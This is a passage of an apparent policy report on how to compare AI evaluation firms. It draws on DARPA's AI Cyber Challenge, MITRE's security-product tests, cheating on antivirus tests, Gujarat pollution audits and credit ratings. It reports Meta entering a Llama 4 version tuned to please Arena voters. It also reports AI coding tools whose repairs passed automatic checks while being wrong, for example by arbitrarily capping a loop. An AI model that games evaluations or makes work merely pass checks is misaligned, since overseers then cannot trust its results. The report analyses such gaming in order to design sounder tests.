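| Bundle linking the submissions about one flaw | –7 to 7 |

Speed determined where in the range a proof, repair or verdict fell. An immediate repair earned six points, and one at the last minute earned three. The organisers then reduced a team's score on each project according to its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report a 6% cut for a team that was right half the time and 13% for one that was right 40% of the time, which fits the formula

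$$\text{multiplier} = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

where $r$ is the share of submissions that were right. This is lenient. It suits a research contest that wants teams to take risks, but an agency short of staff might want a heavier penalty for false alarms.

Too heavy a penalty, however, can reward doing nothing. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) recounts that after DARPA's previous contest of this type, which ended in 2016, a competitor claimed to have simulated an entry that took no action and found that it would have placed third. In the 2025 contest, such an entry would have scored zero.

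### What the seven systems found

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 flaws (37%) and repaired 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024). The two rounds used different projects, so better systems may not explain the whole rise.

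An agency hiring one evaluator would not get the combined 86%. The scores of the individual teams, from Zhang and colleagues, were far apart:

| Team | Points for proofs | Points for repairs | Accuracy penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | –0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | –0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | –16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | –13.5 | 153.7 |
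| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | –0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | –0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | –1.1 | 9.6 |

The final score also includes verdicts and bundles. A proof earned at most two points, so Team Atlanta must have proved at least 40 flaws, including any that weren't planted. 42-b3yond-6ug must have proved at least 36, more than any other team except the winner, but it finished sixth because a software bug spoiled most of its repair submissions. Final rank would therefore have been a poor guide for an agency that only wanted to find flaws.

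Much of the gap between teams came from how reliably their systems ran rather than their skill at finding flaws. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped scoring partway through, probably because of one very large project that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues ran standard methods on the same 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program varied inputs until it crashes, found 34 of them alone. They estimate that a system that applied standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Reliability is worth paying for, but the ranking would mislead a buyer who took it as a measure of skill at finding flaws.

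The automatic checks also let through some bad repairs. The researchers had two ordinary AI coding tools write repairs. Of the repairs that passed every automatic check, experts judged 38% of one tool's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some repairs for an endless loop, for example, just set an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions. Checking each tool's repairs by hand took a person-week. Organisers who compare evaluators will need a similar budget for human graders, since a finding about an AI system is usually harder to verify than a crash.

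DARPA reported a cost of about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every single success as a task, whether a proof, a repair, a verdict or a bundle. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws DARPA counted (54 planted and 18 real). That is still cheap for security work, but the figure excludes two years of development and a prize fund of $29.5 million.

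### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

There are good reasons to doubt it. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested eight fuzzers on 16 programs and found that the typical planted bug took less time to find than the typical real one. Years of testing have often removed the easy bugs from real software, whereas planted bugs are new. The organisers of DARPA's contest modelled most of their planted bugs on past flaws, but at least three were plainly artificial back doors, marked with the word "flag", which a system could repair by deleting them.

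The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time of the final, 11 of them repaired, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, 12 of them repaired. Every team found at least one, including Lacrosse, which did badly on the planted flaws. Some of the projects were already in a public continuous fuzzing programme, which had probably removed many of their easier flaws, but the organisers added other projects to that programme for the contest.

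DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million more to work on important software outside the contest. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Their skill at the contest evidently carried over to real work, but they first had to modify their systems, partly so that they could find real flaws instead of synthetic ones.

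These results don't give a hit rate for real flaws, because nobody knows how many the systems missed. Suppose, as before, that half of all systems have a serious flaw. If an evaluator finds 86% of such flaws, the chance that one remains after a clean report is 12%. If it finds real flaws only half as often as planted ones, the chance is 36%. An agency therefore should not use a contest's hit rate in that calculation without adjusting it.

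Using the contest to choose between evaluators is easier to defend. If planted flaws are easier for everyone to find, the scores will be too high but the ranking may still be right. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* supports this up to a point, since it found planted bugs useful for showing the strengths and weaknesses of different fuzzers. In TrojAI, however, the ranking changed with the type of target. An organiser could reduce this risk by planting several kinds of flaw, basing them on faults from real incidents, and checking later whether the firms that scored well also found more flaws in paid work.

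### Contests for software and contests for firms

Both programmes deliberately kept people out, so neither measured the human judgement that evaluation firms mostly sell. A good red-teamer decides where to look, asks the developer's engineers awkward questions and judges which problems matter to the client. DARPA's systems did little of this. DARPA did reward systems for connecting their findings in bundles, but it used software to score them. Afterwards, the teams had to adapt their systems to write reports people could easily read.

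The flaws were also ones that a program can check. When an AI assistant gives a benefits caseworker outdated advice, nothing crashes, and two competent people may disagree about how serious the error is. The organiser of a contest involving such errors would have to settle these questions in advance, as researchers have begun to do in exercises where human teams audit language models with planted behaviours.

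Software is much easier to test repeatedly than a human team. NIST could run an old detector on a new set of models and get a fair result because the detector had not changed. A human team remembers the last target, and its best member may have left for another firm. Someone would also have to pay for 371 weeks of work if seven firms each spent just one week on each of 53 projects. A comparison of firms would therefore have to use far fewer targets, so luck would affect the ranking more.

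But contest results for software soon go out of date. Zhang and colleagues point to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, as a sign of how quickly AI has improved at finding and repairing flaws since the final. An agency could rerun an automated contest every few months on new targets, at little cost once the targets exist. That would be a reasonable way to compare evaluation firms' tools, but the agency would still need a separate exercise for the people who run the tools and interpret the results. Commercial vendors would also have more to gain than research teams from exploiting the rules, as they have in MITRE's public tests of security products.

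## MITRE's tests of security products, and how vendors game or leave them

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has tested commercial security products against simulated attacks since 2019. Most are endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, software that runs on an organisation's laptops and servers and alerts security staff to possible intruders. The best-known companies entered for years, and then many stopped. Their reasons matter for a comparison of AI evaluation vendors, because those vendors would also have reputations to protect.

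### How MITRE runs a round

The tests, called ATT&CK Evaluations, are named after MITRE's catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use. Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that analysts first choose a known hacking group and work out from public reports how it operates. Other staff build the tools and a mock company network, then attack the network as the group would. Because MITRE carries out every step of the attack, anyone can calculate a product's hit rate by counting the steps it detected.

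MITRE tests each vendor's product over several days. In the 2024 round, it first ran the attack to see what the product would detect. The vendor then had a day to change settings for a retest, and MITRE finished by testing whether the product could block attacks, according to *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers. Vendors know beforehand which group of attackers MITRE will imitate, so Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluation "a kind of open-book test".

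Vendors enter MITRE's tests voluntarily, as its customers. Chelmo (2026) says in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Evals* that vendors' engineers spend months preparing. Chelmo is a marketing director at Exabeam, a security company whose software uses data from EDR products.

### Results without a ranking

MITRE publishes every vendor's results but does not rank the vendors. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that the tests are "not a competitive analysis" and that MITRE works with each vendor separately. MITRE wants buyers to choose the product that suits their own network, which is reasonable because buyers differ in how many alerts their staff can check.

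The vendors produced their own rankings anyway:

| Round | Vendor | Result it advertised |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | SentinelOne | 108 of 109 steps detected |
| 2023 | Palo Alto Networks | The only "perfect score" |
| 2023 | CrowdStrike and Microsoft | 100% coverage |
| 2024 | SentinelOne | 100% detection, no delays, and 88% fewer alerts than other vendors |
| 2024 | Palo Alto Networks | 100% detection at the most detailed level |
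| 2025 | CrowdStrike and Sophos | 100% detection |

The 2024 claims come from Viscusi's *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* and from Palo Alto Networks itself. Techzine reports the others. These claims can all be accurate. In 2023, CrowdStrike and Microsoft counted attack steps as detected even when a product only logged them without alerting anyone. Palo Alto Networks alone claimed a perfect score by the stricter measure, which required an alert.

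Vendors also chose whom to compare themselves with. Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* accuses rivals of leaving out smaller companies that beat them and of claiming to beat companies that had not taken part. Cynet sells a competing product, but a buyer could check these accusations against MITRE's published data.

MITRE chose not to rank the products, which left vendors' marketing departments to choose the measure. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* says that many security staff struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE has not said which outcomes are better. An organiser can avoid a single ranking and still define two or three official figures, such as the hit rate and the number of false alarms, and publish them side by side for every vendor.

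### A special version for the testers

In 2015, three antivirus laboratories found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had been sending them a different product from the one most of its customers used. An antivirus engine is the component that decides whether a file is malicious. In every copy Qihoo submitted, an engine from another company, Bitdefender, was switched on and Qihoo's own was off. Customers in its main markets got the reverse by default. The laboratories said the default settings gave these customers considerably less protection and probably more false alarms.

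The laboratories withdrew Qihoo's certifications for the year. Qihoo denied manipulation and said it had declared the configuration when it submitted the software, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. It also announced it would stop taking part in the three laboratories' tests.

A tester's obvious defence is to download the product as a customer would, but this can fail too. The joint statement *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior* says that Qihoo had put altered copies on parts of its websites that appeared to be public. Chelmo suggests buying a copy from a reseller, as researchers at the University of Piraeus have done, which would be harder for a vendor to anticipate.

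AV-TEST later tested Qihoo's product in both configurations and labelled the results. In October 2017, it gave the default version 1 point out of 6 for protection and no certificate. With two outside engines added, the same product got 4 points and a certificate. The labelling worked well because buyers could see how much protection came from settings that most people never change. By then, Qihoo had returned to at least one of the tests it had said it would leave.

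Something similar happened with AI models in April 2025. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please human voters. Arena said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It then added the public version to the ranking. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

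An evaluation firm has no product version to swap, but it can reserve its best staff for the test. A written promise about staffing would help a little, but blind tests like those given to drug-testing laboratories would help more.

### Settings tuned to the test

A week after catching Qihoo, the same laboratories caught Tencent gaming an AV-TEST test that measures how much an antivirus product slows a computer down while it runs common programs. Tencent's software skipped the files and programs that AV-TEST used, so it finished quickly. All recent public versions contained these exceptions, so ordinary users had them too, and buying a copy in a shop would not have exposed Tencent. An attacker who learned of the list could have hidden malware in one of the exempted files.

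AV-TEST had already been changing the programs from one test to the next, but the list changed too. In The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015), John Hawes of Virus Bulletin explained that each copy of the software sent data back to Tencent, which made it very difficult to keep a test secret. The laboratories took away Tencent's 2015 awards, and Virus Bulletin promised stricter controls on participants, according to iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*.

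NIST avoided this problem in the TrojAI contest by running every detector on machines with no internet access. That would be hard to do when comparing evaluation firms, because their staff use online tools and cloud-based AI models. An organiser would instead have to retire each target after use.

Security vendors tune their products for MITRE's tests too, a practice Chelmo calls "MITRE Mode". Chelmo says that during the 2023 round many vendors added a leaked copy of MITRE's testing tool to the lists of threats their products recognise, but doesn't name them. A product could then detect the tool without being able to detect the hacking group MITRE was using it to imitate. Techzine reports that in 2024 some vendors chose settings that matched MITRE's criteria but would have been unworkable for a real security team.

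MITRE has two main defences against gaming. It imitates different attackers each year, which makes it hard to reuse old answers but also means nobody can tell from the scores whether a product has improved since last year. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepts that the tests do not measure progress over time. MITRE also shows in the results where a vendor changed settings during the test, but this misses whatever the vendor did in the months beforehand.

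### Flooding the report with alerts

A product that flags everything will detect every attack. Forrester reports that in the 2024 round, one vendor's product produced more than a million alerts over three scenarios. One product raised over 5,000 alerts marked high or critical, while others raised fewer than 10. At one minute per alert, an analyst would need about 83 hours to review 5,000 alerts, which is too long to catch the attacker.

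Forrester also estimated the cost of storing the alerts from a ransomware attack on 10,000 computers. It was under one cent for some products and $471 for another. At Forrester's assumed price and alert size, that is about 2 alerts per computer for the former and 157,000 for the latter. The $471 is a trivial expense for a company of that size, but the alerts also take up a significant amount of analysts' time, and a real one is easy to miss among thousands of useless ones.

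In the same round, MITRE acted against flooding by adding harmless background activity to the network, counting false alarms and publishing the number of alerts. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, said some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates (CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*).

For 2025, MITRE gave more weight to accurate alerts that security staff could act on (MITRE, 2025). It also ran one test in which everything on the network was harmless, and Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked something. Flooding seems to have declined, since CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Some of the improvement may come from the change in participants, because eight fewer companies entered.

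MITRE also had to drop one 2025 test because it could not reliably tell an attacker's actions from an administrator's normal work. An organiser would face the same difficulty with AI flaws that competent evaluators judge differently.

Counting false alarms may also have led some vendors to leave the next round. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the software company ManageEngine, suggested this as one reason, saying that alert volume is always a challenge for vendors to tune.

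### Choosing which results to publish

A company can also enter a test many times and publish its best result. The best-documented case is on Arena. Its scores work so that if one model leads another by $d$ points, the chance that it wins a vote between them, leaving ties aside, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

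*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and then publish the score of only one. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's came just before it released Llama 4. The paper's conference abstract adds that the provider with 27 versions made one public, which ranked second.

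This inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is an estimate with some random error, and the highest of several estimates will usually be too high. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 10 scores will be about $1.5\sigma$ too high on average, and the best of 27 about $2\sigma$.

The researchers tried it with two identical copies of a small model, entered under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. The margins of error were around ±20 points, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 10 if they are 95% intervals. With that $\sigma$, a developer with 27 identical models could expect its best score to be about 20 points too high. Two versions that did differ scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

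The paper's simulation is less convincing. It gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena correctly replied that the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would fall to zero as new visitors voted. Arena also pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who enters many versions benefits from that kind of error.

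The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena said that any developer may test as many versions as it has room for, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year. The paper discloses Cohere's role.

Arena is right that luck fades as fresh votes come in. It also thinks it is good if private testing helps a developer find its best model. But the version that wins the most votes may not be the best for other purposes. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from none to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test based on Arena's questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human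 voters.

The researchers recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. It first promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Under its stricter policy of April 2026, the score of any privately tested model is preliminary until enough people have voted since the model's release. This should remove most of the luck, but developers can still test several versions and keep the other results to themselves. Willison had considered this the most important criticism and thought Arena's first reply had skipped it. The organiser of a comparison of evaluators could allow each firm one scored attempt per target and publish all the results.

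### The withdrawals of 2025

The number of participants in MITRE's tests fell from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced on 13 June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). All three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. Microsoft had used its MITRE results in advertising as recently as December 2024. SentinelOne (2025) still said it strongly supported the tests and called them unequalled when "done right".

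Clancy agreed that the tests take up a lot of vendors' time, and admitted two mistakes. MITRE tries to make each round harder, and may have gone too far in 2025, when it added attacks on cloud services. It had also let lapse an annual forum where vendors helped set the objectives. Trifiletti, on MITRE's behalf, was less frank and attributed the changing numbers to "the natural tempo of the program".

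Others thought the tests had become advertising. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called them "vendor theater" and said companies spent heavily on publicity instead of better security. CrowdStrike still took part in 2025 and, according to Techzine, was proud of its 100% score.

The withdrawals also made the results less useful to buyers. In 2024, about two-thirds of participants detected fewer than half of the attack steps. In 2025, after weaker participants had left, the average detection rate was close to 100%. If a third of the companies in a test score 100% and the rest score 45%, the average is 63%. If the rest stay away the next year, the average rises to 100% even though no product has improved. The attacks and scoring also changed between the two rounds, so a buyer can't tell how much of the rise came from better products.

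MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026 to support its ATT&CK work, including the evaluations. The tests have continued, and in May a security company, Field Effect (2026), announced it would take part again. But by September several large vendors had joined a rival test called PIVOT, run by the British company SE Labs. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) names Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027, after analysts at Gartner and Forrester check the evidence.

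Palo Alto Networks evidently had no objection to public testing in general. PIVOT was also less risky for vendors to enter, because SE Labs first ran a private pilot and used the vendors' comments to refine the full test. Cisco and Trend Micro took part in the pilot but are not among the five companies that Poireault names, though that list may be incomplete. A rehearsal helps an organiser fix technical problems, as it did in DARPA's contest. But if entry is voluntary, it also lets a vendor find out that it would do badly and withdraw before anyone else knows.

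### Voluntary entry and entry as a condition of sale

According to Chelmo, a great result is a marketing opportunity and a poor one means months of damage control. Let $p$ be the vendor's chance of a good result, $G$ what it gains from one, $L$ what it loses from a poor one, $C$ the cost of taking part, and $A$ the sales it loses by staying away. It is better off entering if

$$pG - (1-p)L - C > -A$$

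Suppose a good result is worth $3 million, a poor one costs $5 million, preparation costs $1 million, and customers don't mind if a vendor stays out, so $A$ is zero. The vendor should then enter only if its chance of a good result is above 75%, so weaker vendors leave first. Once nearly every remaining vendor scores 100%, a perfect result no longer impresses customers. If $G$ falls to $1 million, even a vendor that is certain of a perfect score only breaks even. None of the three companies gave this as a reason for leaving, but it would explain why two of them left after results they had advertised as perfect.

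Customers could keep vendors in the test by assuming the worst about any that stay away. That works poorly on a company like Microsoft, which is already well known and whose customers would find it expensive to switch.

A large buyer can raise $A$ directly by making entry a condition of sale. With the original figures, if a vendor stands to lose $4 million in government contracts by staying out, it should enter whenever its chance of a good result is above 25%. At $6 million, it should enter if it has any chance of a good result. The organiser could then count false alarms or choose harder targets without worrying that half the participants would leave. The published results would also include the weak firms, which a buyer most needs to know about.

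The condition would not stop gaming and would probably make it worse, because firms would have more money at stake. The buyer would still need to use unfamiliar targets, count false alarms and commit to publishing every result. It should also consider paying firms' preparation costs, because a large firm can spare engineers for a month more easily than a nonprofit with a dozen staff. If small firms drop out because of the expense, the comparison will favor firms for their size rather than their skill.

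The buyer must also be willing to lose a supplier. FedRAMP struggled with this in the case of Microsoft's GCC High. It also dropped its plan to publish assessors' prices when the industry objected. Evaluation firms are much smaller than Microsoft and easier to replace, so a threat to stop hiring one is more believable. But the threat works only on firms that want government work. Transluce, which charged OpenAI nothing for its assessment, might decline to take part.

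## Who hires and pays the auditor: pollution audits in Gujarat and credit ratings

A condition of sale can get an evaluator to take part in a test, but the evaluator then goes back to clients who may prefer a short report. Outsiders could not measure how much the assessors of Microsoft's GCC High had left out of their reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers were able to check pollution auditors' reports by sending a second team to repeat the measurements. They also changed who chose and paid the auditor at about half of the factories.

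### Audits that the factory bought

A 1996 order of Gujarat's High Court required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm to the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, which spent about a day there in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to both the factory and the board.

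The scheme had safeguards much like FedRAMP's. Audit teams needed members with particular degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

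The board thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the scheme because the board did nothing with the reports. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to put the data to "meaningful use" (Pande 2016).

### The experiment

The researchers worked with the board and included all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. A random draw assigned 233 of them to new terms for the 2009 and 2010 audits.

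| | 240 ordinary plants | 233 reformed plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool that the researchers had raised |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in 2009; 35,000 to 52,500 in 2010, depending on accuracy |
| Repeat measurements | One round near the end, which auditors did not expect | A random 20% of readings throughout |

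Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, or backchecks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of factory, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.

In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant $p$ they compared the auditor's reading $a_p$ with the backcheck $b_p$, in units of the backchecks' standard deviation $\sigma_p$:

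$$\Delta_p = \frac{a_p - b_p}{\sigma_p}$$

They averaged these differences over the water pollutants and the air pollutants, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The differences kept their sign, so a reading that was too high could offset one that was too low. The formula therefore penalised bias in the plant's favour more than carelessness.

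### False readings and pollution

At the ordinary plants, the backchecks found 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%. The auditors' figures for soot and dust from boiler chimneys were especially suspicious because about 73% of them fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the backcheckers were. A plant could have cut its pollution on the day of the audit, and then even an honest auditor would have recorded less pollution than the backcheck did. That may account for part of the gap, but it would not easily explain why so many audit readings were just under the limit, where a made-up figure would show compliance without looking implausibly low.

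Under the new terms, the gap of 29 percentage points shrank to about 5, a fall of roughly 80%. The figures also allow a rough estimate of the effective hit rate, $h \times r$, the share of problems that an evaluator both finds and reports. Auditors at ordinary plants reported 15.5% of readings as violations, while the backchecks implied 44.3%. If every reported violation was real, these auditors reported about 35% of actual violations. The same calculation gives 86% for reformed plants. The experiment cannot separate the effect of auditors never taking a measurement, which lowers $h$, from that of auditors taking it and hiding the result, which lowers $r$.

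In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and they provide the most useful result for a buyer of evaluations. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one, so better firms joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement. Comparing each firm's readings directly with the backchecks gives weaker evidence, because that sample is much smaller and the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.12$).

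Pollution was also lower at reformed plants, where average readings about six months after the last audits were 0.21 standard deviations below those at ordinary plants. A few very dirty ordinary plants contributed to this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' research network, puts the fall at 28% for air and water pollutants. In the paper, most of the improvement is in water pollution, and the estimate for air is small enough that it could be due to chance.

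Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because moderately dirty plants had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. Honest evaluations are likewise unlikely to improve AI systems much if an agency buys them whatever the evaluator says.

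### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot answer this, because every reformed plant got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would do anything alone. A simple inequality shows how the parts depend on each other. Let $c$ be what an auditor saves by inventing its readings, $b$ what a favourable report is worth to it in bribes or repeat business, $q$ the chance of a backcheck, and $L$ what it loses if caught. Honest work pays if

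$$qL > c + b$$

Random assignment reduces $b$, because the plant can no longer rehire a lenient auditor. Backchecks raise $q$. A higher fee raises $L$, because the auditor has more to lose if the board drops it. The researchers estimated $c$ at about 26,000 rupees in travel and laboratory costs. With a 20% chance of a backcheck and no bribe, being caught would have to cost the auditor at least 130,000 rupees, or nearly three fees, to make honest work worthwhile. The fee rise alone would not have been enough, because it averaged 21,000 rupees, less than the cost of honest work, and without backchecks an auditor could have kept the money and continued to invent results.

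The accuracy bonus started a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at reformed plants had been falling gradually during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Nobody randomised the timing, so something else could have changed that January, but reported pollution did not jump at ordinary plants. Backchecks may also work partly by surprise. Towards the end of the study, auditors who had recently had an unexpected backcheck at an ordinary plant became more accurate at other ordinary plants.

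Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive", and the cost estimate excludes some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### What India kept

Gujarat adopted part of the reform in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's account does not mention backchecks (repeat measurements) or a bonus for accuracy. The board may have dropped the backchecks, which had lapsed before. The court's original order had proposed them, but they "had fallen out of the scheme over time", according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in *Making environmental audits honest*. Backchecks are easy to drop because they cost money every year and are unpopular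 with the people they catch.

Better assignment of auditors did not fix every problem with the audits. *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* (2022), a report by India's national auditor, the CAG, found that the audit reports did not assess how polluting a particular industry was likely to be and that the public could not see the environmental information.

In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that extend random assignment to the whole country. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still mentions audits assigned by a project's owner, which may let some owners keep choosing their auditors. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. In Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, two law students object that this makes the audits merely advisory and that the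 rules do not require anyone to publish the audits. The override seems sensible if the official has measured again, as the engineering colleges did, but much less so if the official simply disagrees. It is too early for results. The National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* says the council took charge of the scheme in March 2026, and in late May the council was still telling auditors that application forms would follow.

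### How bond issuers came to pay for their own ratings

A credit rating grades the risk that a borrower will not repay. John Moody began selling ratings of railway bonds to investors in 1909, and investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the rating agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. One common explanation is the photocopier, which let investors share a rating manual that only one of them had bought. Issuers also became more willing to pay after the railway company Penn Central defaulted in 1970 and made investors nervous. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote certain agencies' ratings into its rules for brokers, which made a rating harder to do without.

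The change created a natural experiment because Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did not until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie later compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers, and rose to match once S&P charged them too. S&P raised its ratings mainly for bonds where its conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in large fees, though the comparison does not prove that the earlier ratings were more accurate.

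Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from inside a single rating agency. Griffin and Tang studied complex securities built from pools of debt and found that the agency's surveillance team, which monitored ratings after they were issued, judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so some people at the agency could evidently see the problem.

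Ratings shopping makes the conflict worse. An issuer asks several agencies for a preliminary opinion, then pays for the most favourable one. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one grade, the best of their three ratings will be about 0.85 of a grade too generous on average. The same effect inflated scores on Arena. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to charge up front, so that an agency would earn something even if the issuer went elsewhere, but issuers could still choose the most favourable rating.

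### Default statistics

Rating agencies registered with the SEC already have to publish something close to a hit rate: how often the borrowers in each grade later defaulted, over one, three and ten years. Unlike proficiency test results, these figures come from the agencies' ordinary paid work, so in principle they reflect an agency's leniency as well as its skill.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2010 that readers could not compare the early figures across rating agencies, because the SEC had not specified how to calculate them and the agencies used different methods. The agencies also had to release samples of past ratings, but these did not contain enough information for outsiders to calculate the figures themselves.

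How an agency counts withdrawn ratings can greatly change its reported default rate. Suppose an agency rated 1,000 bonds A ten years ago, later withdrew 300 of those ratings, and 20 of the other 700 bonds defaulted. The default rate is 2% if the agency counts all 1,000 bonds and 2.9% if it leaves out those with withdrawn ratings. An agency could also make its record look better by withdrawing ratings from borrowers in trouble.

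In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required credit rating agencies to publish comparable statistics on how their ratings performed, and in 2014 the SEC prescribed a standard table. For each grade, an agency must now show what share of the ratings in place on a given date had ended in default, repayment or withdrawal by the end of the period. It must also publish its rating histories in machine-readable form, though it can wait a year for ratings that issuers paid for.

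A reader still has to be careful with the table, because agencies rate different bonds and an A does not correspond to a specific default rate. An agency may rank borrowers well and still place all of them a grade too high. Defaults are rare among highly rated bonds, so a ten-year record may include only a handful of defaults, most of them in one recession. The fairest comparison would use only bonds that both agencies had rated.

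There is little sign that the statistics have changed who gets the work. S&P, Moody's and Fitch still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings. This is partly because of habit and investment rules that name the three, but an issuer also has no obvious reason to choose the agency with the most accurate record if another will give it a better grade. In 2020 a committee that advises the SEC on bond markets was still asking it to consider fuller disclosure and letting bondholders vote on the agency an issuer had picked.

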